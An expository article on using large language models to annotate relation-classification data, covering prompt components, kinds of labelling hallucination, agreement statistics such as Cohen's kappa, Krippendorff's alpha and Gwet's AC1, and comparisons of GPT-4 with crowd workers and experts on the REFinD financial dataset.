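# Language models as annotators of relation labels: agreement between models, agreement with human experts, and the effect of supplying the source sentence

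## What a relation label is and how a language model is asked for one

In relation classification, a natural language processing task, a labeller reads a text that names two things and picks, from a fixed list, the relation that holds between them according to the text. The result is a relation label, such as "founder of", "treats" or "no relation". The labeller may be an expert, a crowd worker paid by the item or, since the early 2020s, a large language model such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 or one of their successors. Researchers mostly want large numbers of labels to train other models, and language models supply them for a small fraction of what people charge. How far the models' labels can be trusted depends on how often they agree with those of experts and with each other, and on whether a model that picks "founder of" based its choice on the text or only recognised the names.

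The difference between a right and a wrong relation label can be small, as in one item from REFinD, a dataset built from the reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The sentence gives three dates for Mississippi Power Company: its incorporation in Maine on November 24, 1924, its admission to do business in Mississippi on December 23 of that year, and its admission in Alabama in 1962. The company and the second date are marked, and the annotator chooses from three labels: "formed on", "acquired on" and "no/other relation". The right label is "no/other relation", because the company was formed a month earlier and none of the labels covers admission to do business in a state. *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators* (Aguda, Siddagangappa and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts chose the right label and crowd workers chose "formed on".

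*GPT-FinRE* (2023) defines the task formally. Let C be the text, e1 and e2 two entities in it, and R a set of predefined relations. The labeller must find the y in R that holds between e1 and e2 within C, or answer "no relation" if nothing in R does. The label applies to the pair only within that text, so the same pair can be labelled "formed on" in one sentence and "no relation" in another. The order of the entities also matters, because "subsidiary of" holds from a subsidiary to its parent company but not from the parent to the subsidiary.

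Researchers score a labeller against a reference label, which they treat as correct. Experts usually set it, and they can be wrong or change their minds. Keinan, Cohen and Tsarfaty (2026) describe a passage in *HeRE*, a Hebrew dataset, that gives the local name of an island near Belgrade after the words "in Serbian". Their first annotator took this as evidence that Serbian is the official language of Serbia. In a later round, two annotators worked under a rule that a relation counts as absent if it needs outside knowledge. Both rejected the relation, which reversed the reference label.

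### What the labels are for, and where they used to come from

Relation labels are used to fill knowledge bases and to train classifiers. Knowledge bases such as Wikidata, Freebase and DBpedia store facts as triples of two entities and a relation, and search engines use them for the box of facts beside the results. People built these databases by hand with great effort, and many links are still missing (Nayak, 2020, *Deep Neural Networks for Relation Extraction*). A small classifier trained on enough labelled sentences can process millions of documents at low cost. Keinan and colleagues released about 1.5 million model-labelled items for training Hebrew systems, and turned the positive ones into a knowledge graph that includes the supporting passage for every link.

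Before language models, labels came from sources such as experts and crowd workers. Experts gave the best labels and cost the most. Crowd workers cost less. For *WebIE* (2023), a dataset of sentences from the web, each proposed triple went to three workers at $0.20 a task. Workers needed at least 2,000 finished tasks and a 99% approval rate to take part.

The third way, distant supervision, needs no human annotators. A program takes two entities that a database links, finds sentences that mention both, and labels each sentence with the relation the database lists. Mintz and colleagues introduced the idea for relations in 2009. *An Overview of Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction* (Hogan, 2022) reports that they matched Freebase against English Wikipedia and got 1.8 million labelled instances of 102 relations.

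Two entities can appear in the same sentence for many reasons, so the relation recorded in the database may not be the one the sentence expresses. In the standard example, given by Nayak, the database lists Hawaii as Barack Obama's birthplace, so a sentence about Obama visiting Hawaii gets the label "birth place". Errors also run the other way. One sentence places the village of Karkuli in West Bengal, but the database lacks that fact, so the program records "none". Hogan cites a manual check by Gao and colleagues in which as many as 53% of the labels were wrong. The Hebrew data look somewhat better. Annotators accepted 61.4% of a sample of 500 automatic matches and 52% of a second set that leaned towards rarer relations. This means that often only about half of the labels that language models now replace or clean up were correct.

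### The parts of a labelling prompt

A labelling prompt is the text a researcher sends to the model for each item. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) print their whole prompt for REFinD, and Aguda and colleagues print six versions of theirs. Together, these prompts include nearly everything that labelling prompts contain.

The prompt begins with a description of the task. Tseng and colleagues tell the model that it is an expert in the field and should follow the guideline strictly. Aguda and colleagues reused the instructions given to REFinD's crowd workers, which makes the comparison between models and workers fairer.

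The source sentence comes next, with the two entities marked inside it. Both teams put double asterisks around the first entity and double underscores around the second, and Tseng and colleagues also add each entity's type in square brackets, such as ORG or DATE. Without the marks, the labeller could not tell which of the three dates in the Mississippi Power sentence to judge.

The closed list of labels comes next. Tseng and colleagues number theirs from 0 to 21 and write each as a short sentence that states which entity types it accepts. Aguda and colleagues show only the options that fit the pair at hand, such as three for a company and a date, and shuffle them so that the model cannot favour a position. The written definitions and rules for the labels make up the codebook, and a weak codebook produces errors that are hard to blame on the labeller. One passage in the Hebrew data describes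 Doubs as a district in France. Every model took this as confirming the Wikidata relation "applies to jurisdiction", but the annotators had rejected it because the property has a narrower administrative meaning than being located somewhere. *Few-Shot Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, a vague label. Its list included "association" as a fallback for cases where annotators could not settle on anything more exact. The model often chose a specific relation instead and was marked wrong, even where the text arguably supported its choice.

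The list nearly always includes "no relation". *Enhancing Language Models for Financial Relation Extraction with Named Entities and Part-of-Speech* (2024) reports that this is the right answer for 45.5% of REFinD and 79.5% of TACRED, an older and larger dataset. The share is even higher when researchers pair every entity in a sentence with every other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Goldsmith*, did that with 1,200 sentences from a dataset called CrossRE and got 39,764 pairs, of which 35,275 had no relation. A labeller that always answered "no relation" would be right on 89% of them but would find none of the real relations. Given only a plain task description, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the reference label on 87% of the pairs that Li and colleagues evaluated but found only a fifth of the real relations. Given a codebook that they had revised against 15 expert-labelled examples, plus retrieved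 examples and reviewed corrections, it found 73% of the real relations at almost the same accuracy.

A prompt may include worked examples, which researchers call "shots", and these can do harm as well as good. In the one-example prompt that Aguda and colleagues print, the example sentence is about a company called LecTec, which organised in 1977 and went public in December 1986. The marked date is December 1986, and the supplied answer wrongly treats it as the date LecTec was formed, the same mistake the crowd workers made on Mississippi Power. The versions that include written reasoning mark 1977 instead, so their answer is correct. A prompt may also request reasoning before the label, with a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". On REFinD this made almost no difference to GPT-4o.

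The last part is the answer format and the program that reads it. Tseng and colleagues require the words "The label is" followed by the choice, so that a script can extract it. Li and colleagues use a parser that checks every response against the permitted labels and the required structure. If only the format is wrong, the system sends the response back and requests a corrected version with the content unchanged. If that fails, it runs the item again from scratch.

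Some prompts ask the model to check a proposed label instead of choosing one from a list. Keinan and colleagues show the model a passage and a triple that distant supervision has already proposed, then ask for a yes or no. This method suits cleaning up existing labels, but it cannot find relations that distant supervision did not propose.

### Two things people call hallucination

Researchers use "hallucination" for two different faults in this work, and the remedies have little in common.

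An out-of-list label is an answer that is not among the permitted ones, such as "licensed to operate on" for Mississippi Power, or a reply that is off the subject. Software can always catch these. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues used a setting in OpenAI's interface that restricted the model's output to the label words. A parser like the one in *Goldsmith* can catch out-of-list labels after the model has produced them.

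An unsupported label is one that the source sentence does not justify. The label "formed on" for December 23 is wrong, but a parser will not detect the error because the label is on the list and in the right format. An unsupported label can also be true. One of the Hebrew passages is about the 2000 Copa Libertadores, a South American football tournament, and mentions Brazil and Venezuela as participants. Distant supervision had proposed that Brazil borders Venezuela. This is true, but nothing in the passage supports it, and most models still answered yes.

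Whether a true but unsupported label counts as an error depends on how the label will be used. It does little damage if someone only wants a list of facts about the world, apart from attaching worthless evidence to a true fact. But it is seriously harmful when training a classifier to read, because the classifier learns that a football report expresses a border relation.

Published figures sometimes mix labels from outside the list with unsupported labels from the list. Aguda and colleagues define hallucination as inventing relations outside the label set or giving off-topic responses. They report rates of 66% to 73% for GPT-4 and 74% to 81% for PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, among items that experts had marked "no/other relation". But after some post-processing, the most common "hallucinated" relations were "agreement with", "shares of", "member of" and "subsidiary of", all of which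 are in REFinD's label set. Much of what they counted was probably unsupported labels from the list, so the figures are poor evidence that GPT-4 could not keep to the short list it was given.

The obvious way to prevent unsupported labels is to give the model the source text. In closed-book labelling, the prompt contains only the entity names, so the model has to rely on information from its training. It would do well on Brazil and Venezuela but could only guess about Mississippi Power and a day in December 1924. In grounded labelling, the prompt contains the source sentence and an instruction to judge by that sentence alone. All the REFinD prompts above supply the sentence, and the Hebrew prompt adds an explicit instruction to answer yes only if the passage states the relation. Even with a grounded prompt, a model can base its answer on the names instead of the sentence, as in the Copa Libertadores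 case. This is called entity bias. The strongest models in the Hebrew study made few such mistakes, while the middling ones made many.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

The idea of using a language model as a cheap labeller dates from 2021. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 label data for nine tasks, including sentiment, topic and summarisation but not relations, and trained smaller models on the results. A sentiment label cost about $0.002 from GPT-3 and $0.11 from a crowd worker. GPT-3's labels cost 50% to 96% less than human labels for the same performance in the trained model. This advantage held on small budgets, but human labels still produced the better model when the budget was ample. ChatGPT and GPT-4 prompted a series of studies in 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers on several text-labelling tasks, Törnberg reported that GPT-4 outperformed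 both crowd workers and experts on political tweets, and Reiss warned that ChatGPT's answers were inconsistent. Few of these tasks needed a specialist, so Aguda and colleagues turned to finance. They found that GPT-4 matched the expert label about 65% of the time, compared with 41% for crowd workers. Labelling their 3,598 sentences with GPT-4 cost between $24 and $51. They estimated that one pass by a human would cost $389, although their own assumptions of 45 seconds an item and $7.25 an hour give about $326.

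By 2026 researchers were using newer models, and cost had pushed much of the work towards small or openly downloadable ones. *Universal NER v2* (2026), which labels entities and not relations, tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 Mini as a compromise between quality and price. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which identifies narrative in web text, checked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-235B and Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B against human labels, then used Gemma to label 25,000 passages. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label relations, and also ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on the entity-labelling part of their study. Keinan and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 with open models and found no measurable difference between GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 31B on 500 expert-labelled items. They used open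 models for the full set of more than 2.5 million items because they could not afford to label that many with a commercial model.

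## What agreement statistics measure

The simplest way to compare two labellers is to count how often they give the same label. This count is misleading for relation labels because "no relation" is so common. Of the CrossRE pairs, 89% have no relation. Two labellers who each marked a random 89% of the pairs "no relation", without reading the text, would agree about 80% of the time on whether a relation exists. Agreement statistics subtract the agreement that guessing would produce. They estimate this amount in different ways, and their estimates differ widely on relation data.

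### Cohen's kappa on two sets of 100 pairs

The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 for two labellers who work through the same items:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items to which two labellers give the same label. Chance agreement is how often they would be expected to match if each kept the same label frequencies but ignored the text. For each label, it multiplies the share of items to which labeller A gave that label by the share to which labeller B gave it, then adds the products. Cohen's kappa is observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. It therefore measures the proportion of the possible agreement above chance that the labellers achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level and negative below it.

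Suppose the two decide, for 100 entity pairs, whether the sentence says that one founded the other, and the relation is common:

| Common relation | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| A: no | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on 80 of the 100 pairs. Each labels half the pairs "yes", so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

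Now suppose the relation is rare:

| Rare relation | B: yes | B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement is now 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is lower than before even though the labellers disagree half as often.

### Why rare relations give low values

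The yes answers explain the drop. When the relation was common, A said yes 50 times and B agreed on 40 of them. When it was rare, A said yes ten times and B agreed on five. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, work this out for two labellers who use a rare label equally often. Let δ be the share of items that both mark with the rare label and ε half the share on which they disagree. Then

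kappa = δ / (δ + ε) − ε / (1 − (δ + ε))

For the rare relation above, this is 0.05/0.10 − 0.05/0.90, which is 0.44 again. The second term is tiny whenever both δ and ε are small, so kappa is close to the share of one labeller's yes answers that the other repeats. Artstein and Poesio conclude that the low figure is justified, because reliable labellers can tell the labels apart, and when nearly every answer is "no", only the rare yes answers test whether they can.

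Many researchers instead consider this a defect and call it the prevalence paradox. Published tables contain much more extreme cases than the one above. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (Sumida, Saeki and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement on features of conversations between people and a chatbot. Three features had 98.2% agreement, yet kappa was 0.65 for questions about the bot, 0.13 for praise of the bot and 0.00 for the bot's references to memory. A fourth had 99.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.00. On 150 utterances, that is less than one disagreement on average, so the zero kappa shows little more than that the label almost never came up.

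Other low kappa values deserve more attention than they get in the papers that report them. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, by Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), three experts checked labels that a language model had put on the reasoning steps of AI agents. The experts agreed on 92.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.067. Two of them disagreed on only five of 415 items (98.8% agreement), but their kappa was slightly negative. This can happen here only if they never marked the same label as wrong. Ríos-García and colleagues attribute the low values to how common "correct" was, and add a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.853. With two labels, this adjusted figure is twice the observed agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6%. The two experts with the negative kappa agreed that nearly all the model's labels were correct, but their ratings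 give no evidence that they could find the same errors.

*Can AI Validate Science?* (2025) reports a similar case. Two annotators marked the sentences that state claims or evidence in 30 scientific papers, and kappa was 0.66 for claims and 0.30 for evidence. The paper describes the lower figure as expected because evidence makes up less than 0.3% of the text. But by Artstein and Poesio's approximation, a kappa of 0.30 means that when one annotator marked a sentence as evidence, the other did so only about three times in ten, which is a concern for anyone training a model to find evidence.

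Critics of kappa are right that its values do not carry over from one dataset to another. Kappa describes a particular set of labels, and it depends on how common the relation is as well as on the labeller's skill. If a model recognises 90% of the true cases of a relation and correctly rejects 90% of the other pairs, its kappa against perfect reference labels is 0.80 when half the pairs have the relation and 0.43 when 5% do. The model is equally skilled in both datasets, but its labels are worse in the second, where it marks 14 of every 100 pairs as having the relation and only about a third of those are correct.

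### Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

With three or more labellers, a study can average Cohen's kappa over all pairs or use Fleiss' kappa (1971). Fleiss' kappa scores each item by the share of labeller pairs that match. If two of three labellers choose "treats" and the third chooses "no relation", one pair in three matches and the item scores 0.33. It estimates chance agreement from all the labels pooled. Because the calculation ignores who gave which label, it suits crowdsourcing, where different workers label different items, but every item must have the same number of labels.

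Fleiss' kappa got its name by historical accident, as Artstein and Poesio explain. It extends Scott's pi, an older coefficient that pools the label frequencies even when there are only two labellers. In practice, pooling rarely changes the result much. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example in which two raters agree on 75 of 100 items, but one uses a particular label 55 times and the other uses it 40 times. Cohen's kappa is 0.51 and Scott's pi is 0.50.

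Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of labellers and with missing labels, excluding only items that have fewer than two labels. This makes it the natural choice when annotators skipped items or the parser rejected some of a model's answers. On complete data with unordered categories, it nearly equals Fleiss' kappa. For the rare relation above, alpha is 0.447.

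Alpha also lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, confusing "formed on" with "acquired on" could count half as much as confusing either with "no relation". Artstein and Poesio warn that different weights give different values for the same labels, which makes weighted alphas hard to interpret. They prefer alpha or another pooled coefficient to Cohen's kappa for testing whether a codebook produces repeatable labels, because the people who label the rest of the data may not be the ones who took part in the test.

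Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 in 2008 to avoid the low values that kappa gives on lopsided data. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement differently. For two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. For the common relation, chance agreement is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. For the rare relation, chance agreement is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 and AC1 is 0.88, twice the value of kappa.

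AgreeStat, which publishes Gwet's handbook, defends the change by criticising how Cohen calculates chance agreement. Cohen multiplies the two labellers' label frequencies, which gives a probability of agreement only if their answers are independent, and two people who have read the same sentence do not answer independently. Gwet instead assumes that labellers guess only on hard items, and that hard items are few when nearly everything falls under one label. AC1 works badly for rare relations, though the criticism of Cohen is partly justified. Two labellers who each independently said yes to a random tenth of the pairs would agree on about 82% of them. Their kappa would be about 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be about 0.78.

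AC1 is most useful alongside kappa, because a large gap between them suggests that some labels are much more common than others. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) specifies both statistics before labelling begins, which prevents choosing the higher one afterwards. In the second round of labelling for one question about 120 agent episodes, agreement was 0.742, AC1 was 0.595 and kappa was 0.306. *Automatic Detection of Causality in Requirement Artifacts* (2021), which labels cause and effect in requirements documents, relies more on AC1. Two of its categories had over 90% agreement but very low kappa. The paper's case for reliability is that AC1 averaged above 0.8, but random labellers can approach that value when a label is rare enough.

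### Long label lists and the weight of "no relation"

A longer list of labels lowers chance agreement. Two labellers who choose at random, with every label equally likely, agree half the time with two labels but only once in 22 times with the 22 labels of REFinD. The same observed agreement therefore gives a higher kappa on a longer list. However, longer lists also require finer distinctions, which lowers observed agreement. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* (2025) shows this by comparing the topic labels that the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave 2,017 web pages with those from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its variant of kappa, which allows a second label, averaged 0.92 for broad topics such as science, 0.86 for finer ones such as mathematics, and 0.71 for the finest, such as algebra.

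In relation data, a dominant "no relation" label keeps chance agreement high even when there are many labels to choose from. The table below assumes that two labellers agree on 90% of pairs and that each answers "no relation" as often as the reference labels do. It leaves out the small amount of chance agreement on the other labels.

| Dataset | "No relation" | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
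| REFinD | 45.5% | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| TACRED | 79.5% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CrossRE pairs | 88.7% | 0.79 | 0.53 |

How a study picks its entity pairs can change kappa by a third of a point even when the quality of the labelling stays the same. Pairing every entity with every other entity adds mostly easy "no relation" items, which raise both observed agreement and chance agreement.

A single figure for the whole list can also hide a relation that the labellers cannot identify. Suppose two labellers go through 1,000 pairs and agree on 980, including 800 that they label "no relation". On the other 20, one always answers "acquired on" and the other always answers "formed on", and the second labeller never uses "acquired on" for any pair. Overall agreement is 98% and kappa is about 0.94, but kappa for "acquired on" against everything else is exactly 0. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social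 media comments to track harms from AI, also reports a kappa of 0.000 in real data wherever one annotator gave every item the dominant label.

The remedy is to treat the list as a series of yes/no questions, one for each relation, and report each separately with its counts. Agreement on each question can be measured with kappa or with positive agreement, which is twice the number of shared yes answers divided by the total number of yes answers from both labellers. For the rare relation above, positive agreement is 10/20, or 0.50, which most readers will find easier to interpret than a kappa of 0.44. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives separate figures for its twelve labelling questions. On science and engineering pages, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.39 for the type of knowledge on a page to 0.92 for its broad topic.

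### "Substantial" and "almost perfect"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually those from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. Landis and Koch called values below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Their example was two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted patient records by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They agreed on 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients. Landis and Koch called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example.

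Other researchers set different thresholds. Fleiss called values from 0.40 to 0.75 intermediate to good. Computational linguists adopted a stricter rule from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who wanted more than 0.8 for good reliability and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. He later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial, intermediate to good, or too low for a tentative conclusion, depending on the scale used.

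Verbal labels for agreement, such as "slight" and "almost perfect", are not comparable across different coefficients. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had pairs of scientists judge whether criticisms in peer reviews were correct. The scientists agreed on 84.7% of 568 criticisms written by people. Kappa was 0.12 and AC1 was 0.81, so the same judgements appear in one row of a table as both "slight" and "almost perfect". On 340 criticisms written by AI, agreement was only three percentage points higher, but kappa was 0.47, or "moderate".

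The University of York teaching page *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out that how much agreement is enough also depends on the use. For training data, the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from noisy labels with random errors, but badly from consistent labels with a few systematic errors. A model that always mistakes a listing date for a founding date makes systematic errors, and no kappa threshold will distinguish it from a model that makes random ones.

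### What 100 to 300 items can establish

An agreement figure from a sample is an estimate, and a confidence interval gives its margin of error. A 95% interval comes from a method that produces a range containing the true value for about 95 of every 100 samples. Researchers can calculate the interval with a formula for large samples or by bootstrapping. To bootstrap, they draw thousands of new samples at random from the original items, with replacement, and measure how much the agreement figure varies among them.

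For the two examples above, the standard large-sample formula gives these intervals for kappa:

| | 100 pairs | 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Common relation, kappa 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.76 | 0.51 to 0.69 |
| Rare relation, kappa 0.44 | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.28 to 0.61 |

With 100 pairs, the interval for the rare relation runs from "slight" to "substantial". AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients* notes that a coefficient of 0.50 from only ten items, with two raters and two labels, is not distinguishable from zero, although it counts as at least moderate on every published scale.

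Raw agreement is easier to estimate precisely. At 90% agreement, the margin of error is about six percentage points with 100 items and between three and four with 300. In *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026), one expert checked 180 of GPT-4o's judgements on whether an answer was hallucinated and agreed with 91.1% of them, with a confidence interval from 86.7% to 95.0%. For each of the three datasets, with 60 items, the margin was about nine points. A sample of this size can show that a labeller is usable overall or that it is unusable, but it cannot rank two labellers a few points apart. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, with 2,017 pages, had standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 on each kappa, which is roughly the precision needed to compare labellers with similar scores.

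A random sample of a few hundred pairs contains too few examples of rare relations to measure agreement on them. At CrossRE's rate, 300 pairs would contain about 34 real relations, divided among all the labels. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each label should occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. A relation that both labellers assign to 5% of pairs would require a sample of 2,000 pairs.

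Researchers can reduce the effect of prevalence on kappa by sampling more of the rare cases. Alansari and colleagues drew equal numbers of answers that GPT-4o had labelled hallucinated and not hallucinated, and kappa and AC1 both came to 0.82. The two scores match because the split was even, though they take the match as proof that prevalence did not distort the score. The kappa also applies to an evenly split sample, and the full data may not be evenly split. To describe agreement in the full dataset, a study with this design has to weight each group by its share of that dataset before calculating the statistics.

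### Repeating a label and getting it right

Agreement between labellers measures reliability, meaning that someone else following the same codebook would produce the same labels. Validity means the labels are correct. Low reliability limits validity. For example, if two labellers disagree on 20% of pairs, at least one of them is wrong each time, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 90%. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because two observers can share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio put it. In the Hebrew study, most of the models made the same mistake about Brazil and Venezuela.

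Shared mistakes raise agreement. Two labellers who are each right on 90% of yes/no items agree on 82% of the items if their errors are independent, and on 100% if they make all the same errors. For this reason, some similarity measures for comparing models adjust kappa for each model's accuracy.

*OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) reports agreement between two models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rated 60 records of AI systems doing scientific work. Their alpha was 0.82 on how autonomous each system was, which the paper labels "near-perfect", but only 0.63 on whether the scientific work was correct. The paper treats the models as stand-ins for people and plans a study with three human experts. Until then, the 0.82 shows only that the two models apply the autonomy scale in much the same way.

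Reliability also requires labellers to work independently, so agreement has to be calculated before they discuss their answers. Labellers who check an existing label are not working independently either. In the study by Ríos-García and colleagues, experts accepted 95.7% of the model's labels, which the researchers note is higher than the 92.6% agreement among the experts. Arithmetic accounts for most of the gap. If two experts each reject about 4% of the labels, and mostly different ones, they disagree with each other on about 8%. The model then agrees with each expert more than the experts agree with each other, whether or not its labels are better than those they would have chosen from scratch.

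Kappa can measure validity if one of the two labellers is a trusted reference. However, it treats both labellers alike, so it does not show which one made the error. When a model and an expert disagree, one can tell which label was wrong only by checking the source sentence and the codebook.

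## Labels from models compared with expert reference labels

Researchers can use trusted reference labels to measure how often a model is right, as well as how often it agrees with other annotators. Aguda and colleagues used such labels to compare GPT-4 with crowd workers on financial relations, and others have run similar tests on shop products and biomedical papers. The models' scores range from near zero to above that of a specially trained classifier. Much of the difference comes from how readily a model answers "no relation", and some comes from mistakes in the reference labels.

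### GPT-4 and crowd workers on REFinD

REFinD contains 28,676 items, of which Aguda and colleagues used 3,598 to limit the cost. The dataset came out in mid-2023, so the models had probably not seen its labels in training. The researchers compared GPT-4, PaLM 2 and MPT Instruct, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. They gave each model six prompts: two with no worked examples, two with one and two with five. They ran each prompt twice at each of two temperatures, 0.2 and 0.7, which produced 72 sets of labels in total. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

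The fairest comparison uses the prompt that repeats the crowd workers' own instructions. With it, GPT-4 matched the expert label on 64.6% of items, against 40.7% for the crowd workers. Their F1 scores were 68.5 and 38.6. F1 combines precision, the share of the relations a labeller assigns that are correct, with recall, the share of the reference relations that the labeller finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

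It is low if either of them is low. Here it probably leaves out "no/other relation", since otherwise it would equal accuracy.

The F1 gap between GPT-4 and the crowd workers is somewhat inflated. The crowd workers' 38.6 is the unweighted average of their scores on six kinds of entity pair. The same average for GPT-4 is about 61, so its 68.5 seems to come from pooling all the items. Accuracy is almost the same under either method, and GPT-4's is still 24 points higher.

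The lead was very uneven. These are the scores from GPT-4's first run with the crowd workers' instructions, at the lower temperature:

| Entity pair | Items | GPT-4 accuracy | Crowd accuracy | GPT-4 F1 | Crowd F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and job title | 655 | 88.7% | 80.4% | 93.7 | 89.0 |
| Organisation and place | 710 | 75.8% | 35.8% | 80.9 | 37.3 |
| Organisation and date | 554 | 74.5% | 45.0% | 56.3 | 31.4 |
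| Person and organisation | 485 | 69.9% | 32.3% | 72.8 | 33.9 |
| Organisation and sum of money | 281 | 43.1% | 29.1% | 47.8 | 26.4 |
| Two organisations | 913 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 15.7 | 13.5 |

On pairs of organisations, the largest group, GPT-4 was wrong almost two times in three, and its F1 was barely higher than the crowd's.

GPT-4's overall accuracy ranged from 58.4% to 65.4% depending on the prompt, PaLM 2's ranged from 53.8% to 63.8%, and MPT Instruct's never exceeded 36.7%. The choice of examples mattered most for dates. GPT-4 labelled 47% of the organisation–date pairs correctly with one worked example and its reasoning, but 83% with five. The single example is about the founding of LecTec, and its answer is a relation. The set of five includes two whose answer is "no relation", one of them about a date on which another company began issuing guarantees. Using only a founding as the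 example may make a model more likely to label other dates as founding dates, although the longer prompt differed in other ways too.

### Consistency and the reliability index

GPT-4 gave very consistent answers. Kappa averaged 0.95 between two runs of the same prompt and was also 0.95 between the two temperatures. Fleiss' kappa across all six prompts was 0.83. PaLM 2 scored 0.88 between runs and 0.79 across prompts, and MPT Instruct scored about 0.40 and 0.31. About a third of GPT-4's labels were wrong, and because it gave nearly the same labels every time, running it again would have uncovered few of these errors.

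When the models were given the crowd workers' instructions, a majority vote of all three was right on 60.7% of items, fewer than GPT-4 alone. The study also reports votes between two models, but there is no majority when two models disagree. The scores for GPT-4 paired with either of the others are the same as those of GPT-4's first run.

Aguda and colleagues designed a reliability index to find the labels that need an expert. Ordinary voting fails when every labeller picks a different label, so the index gives partial credit for similar ones. If K labellers give the answers a₁ to a_K, the confidence in a label l is

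confidence(l) = (sim(a₁, l) + … + sim(a_K, l)) / K

where experts decide how similar any two labels are. The label with the highest confidence wins, and its confidence is the reliability index for that item. Suppose three labellers answer "member of", "employee of" and "founder of". Experts put the similarity of "employee of" at 0.8 to "member of" and 0.6 to "founder of", and that of the other two to each other at 0.4. Confidence in "employee of" is then (0.8 + 1 + 0.6) / 3, or 0.8, which beats 0.73 for "member of" and 0.67 for "founder of".

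The researchers sorted the items from the highest index to the lowest and measured accuracy as they included more items. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were more accurate than the crowd workers' votes on roughly the first 65% of the data, and the researchers recommend expert labelling for the rest. This would save a good deal of expert time, but they found the 65% cutoff by checking against expert labels, so a team with a new dataset and no expert labels would not know where to set its own cutoff.

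The index also failed for the top 20% of items, where the models agreed most but accuracy dropped. One of these items is a sentence about how many Dermira shares the firm Cowen will sell, within limits that Dermira sets. Most models chose "agreement with", but the experts had chosen "shares of". Aguda and colleagues attribute the drop to items that look easy but mislead models and crowd workers in the same way. An expert who reviews only items with a low index will miss these errors.

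The models' labels were affordable. PaLM 2 labelled the whole set for $5 to $9, about a fifth of what GPT-4 cost. MPT Instruct was the least accurate model and the most expensive. It is free to download, but running it on a rented machine cost $29 to $55. These figures exclude the experts' time on the remaining third of the data.

### When the experts saw no relation

Aguda and colleagues recorded a hallucination rate of 66% to 73% for GPT-4 on items where the experts saw no relation. This is surprising because every prompt supplied the source sentence and offered "no/other relation" as an option.

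It is unclear whether this rate counts invented labels, wrong labels from the list, or both. The study's charts of GPT-4's errors have a separate category for invalid choices, but there is no explanation in the text of how it relates to the rate.

The rate fits GPT-4's other scores if it measures how often the model failed to answer "no relation" for items that had none. With the crowd workers' instructions, the recorded rate was 70.2%. If 45.5% of the test items have no relation, as in the full dataset, these failures would account for 32 of GPT-4's 35 percentage points of error, and GPT-4 would have been right on about 94% of the items that did have a relation. Its scores for pairs of organisations (an accuracy of 36.7% and an F1 of 15.7) would also be expected if few of the pairs had a listed relation and GPT-4 assigned one to most of them anyway.

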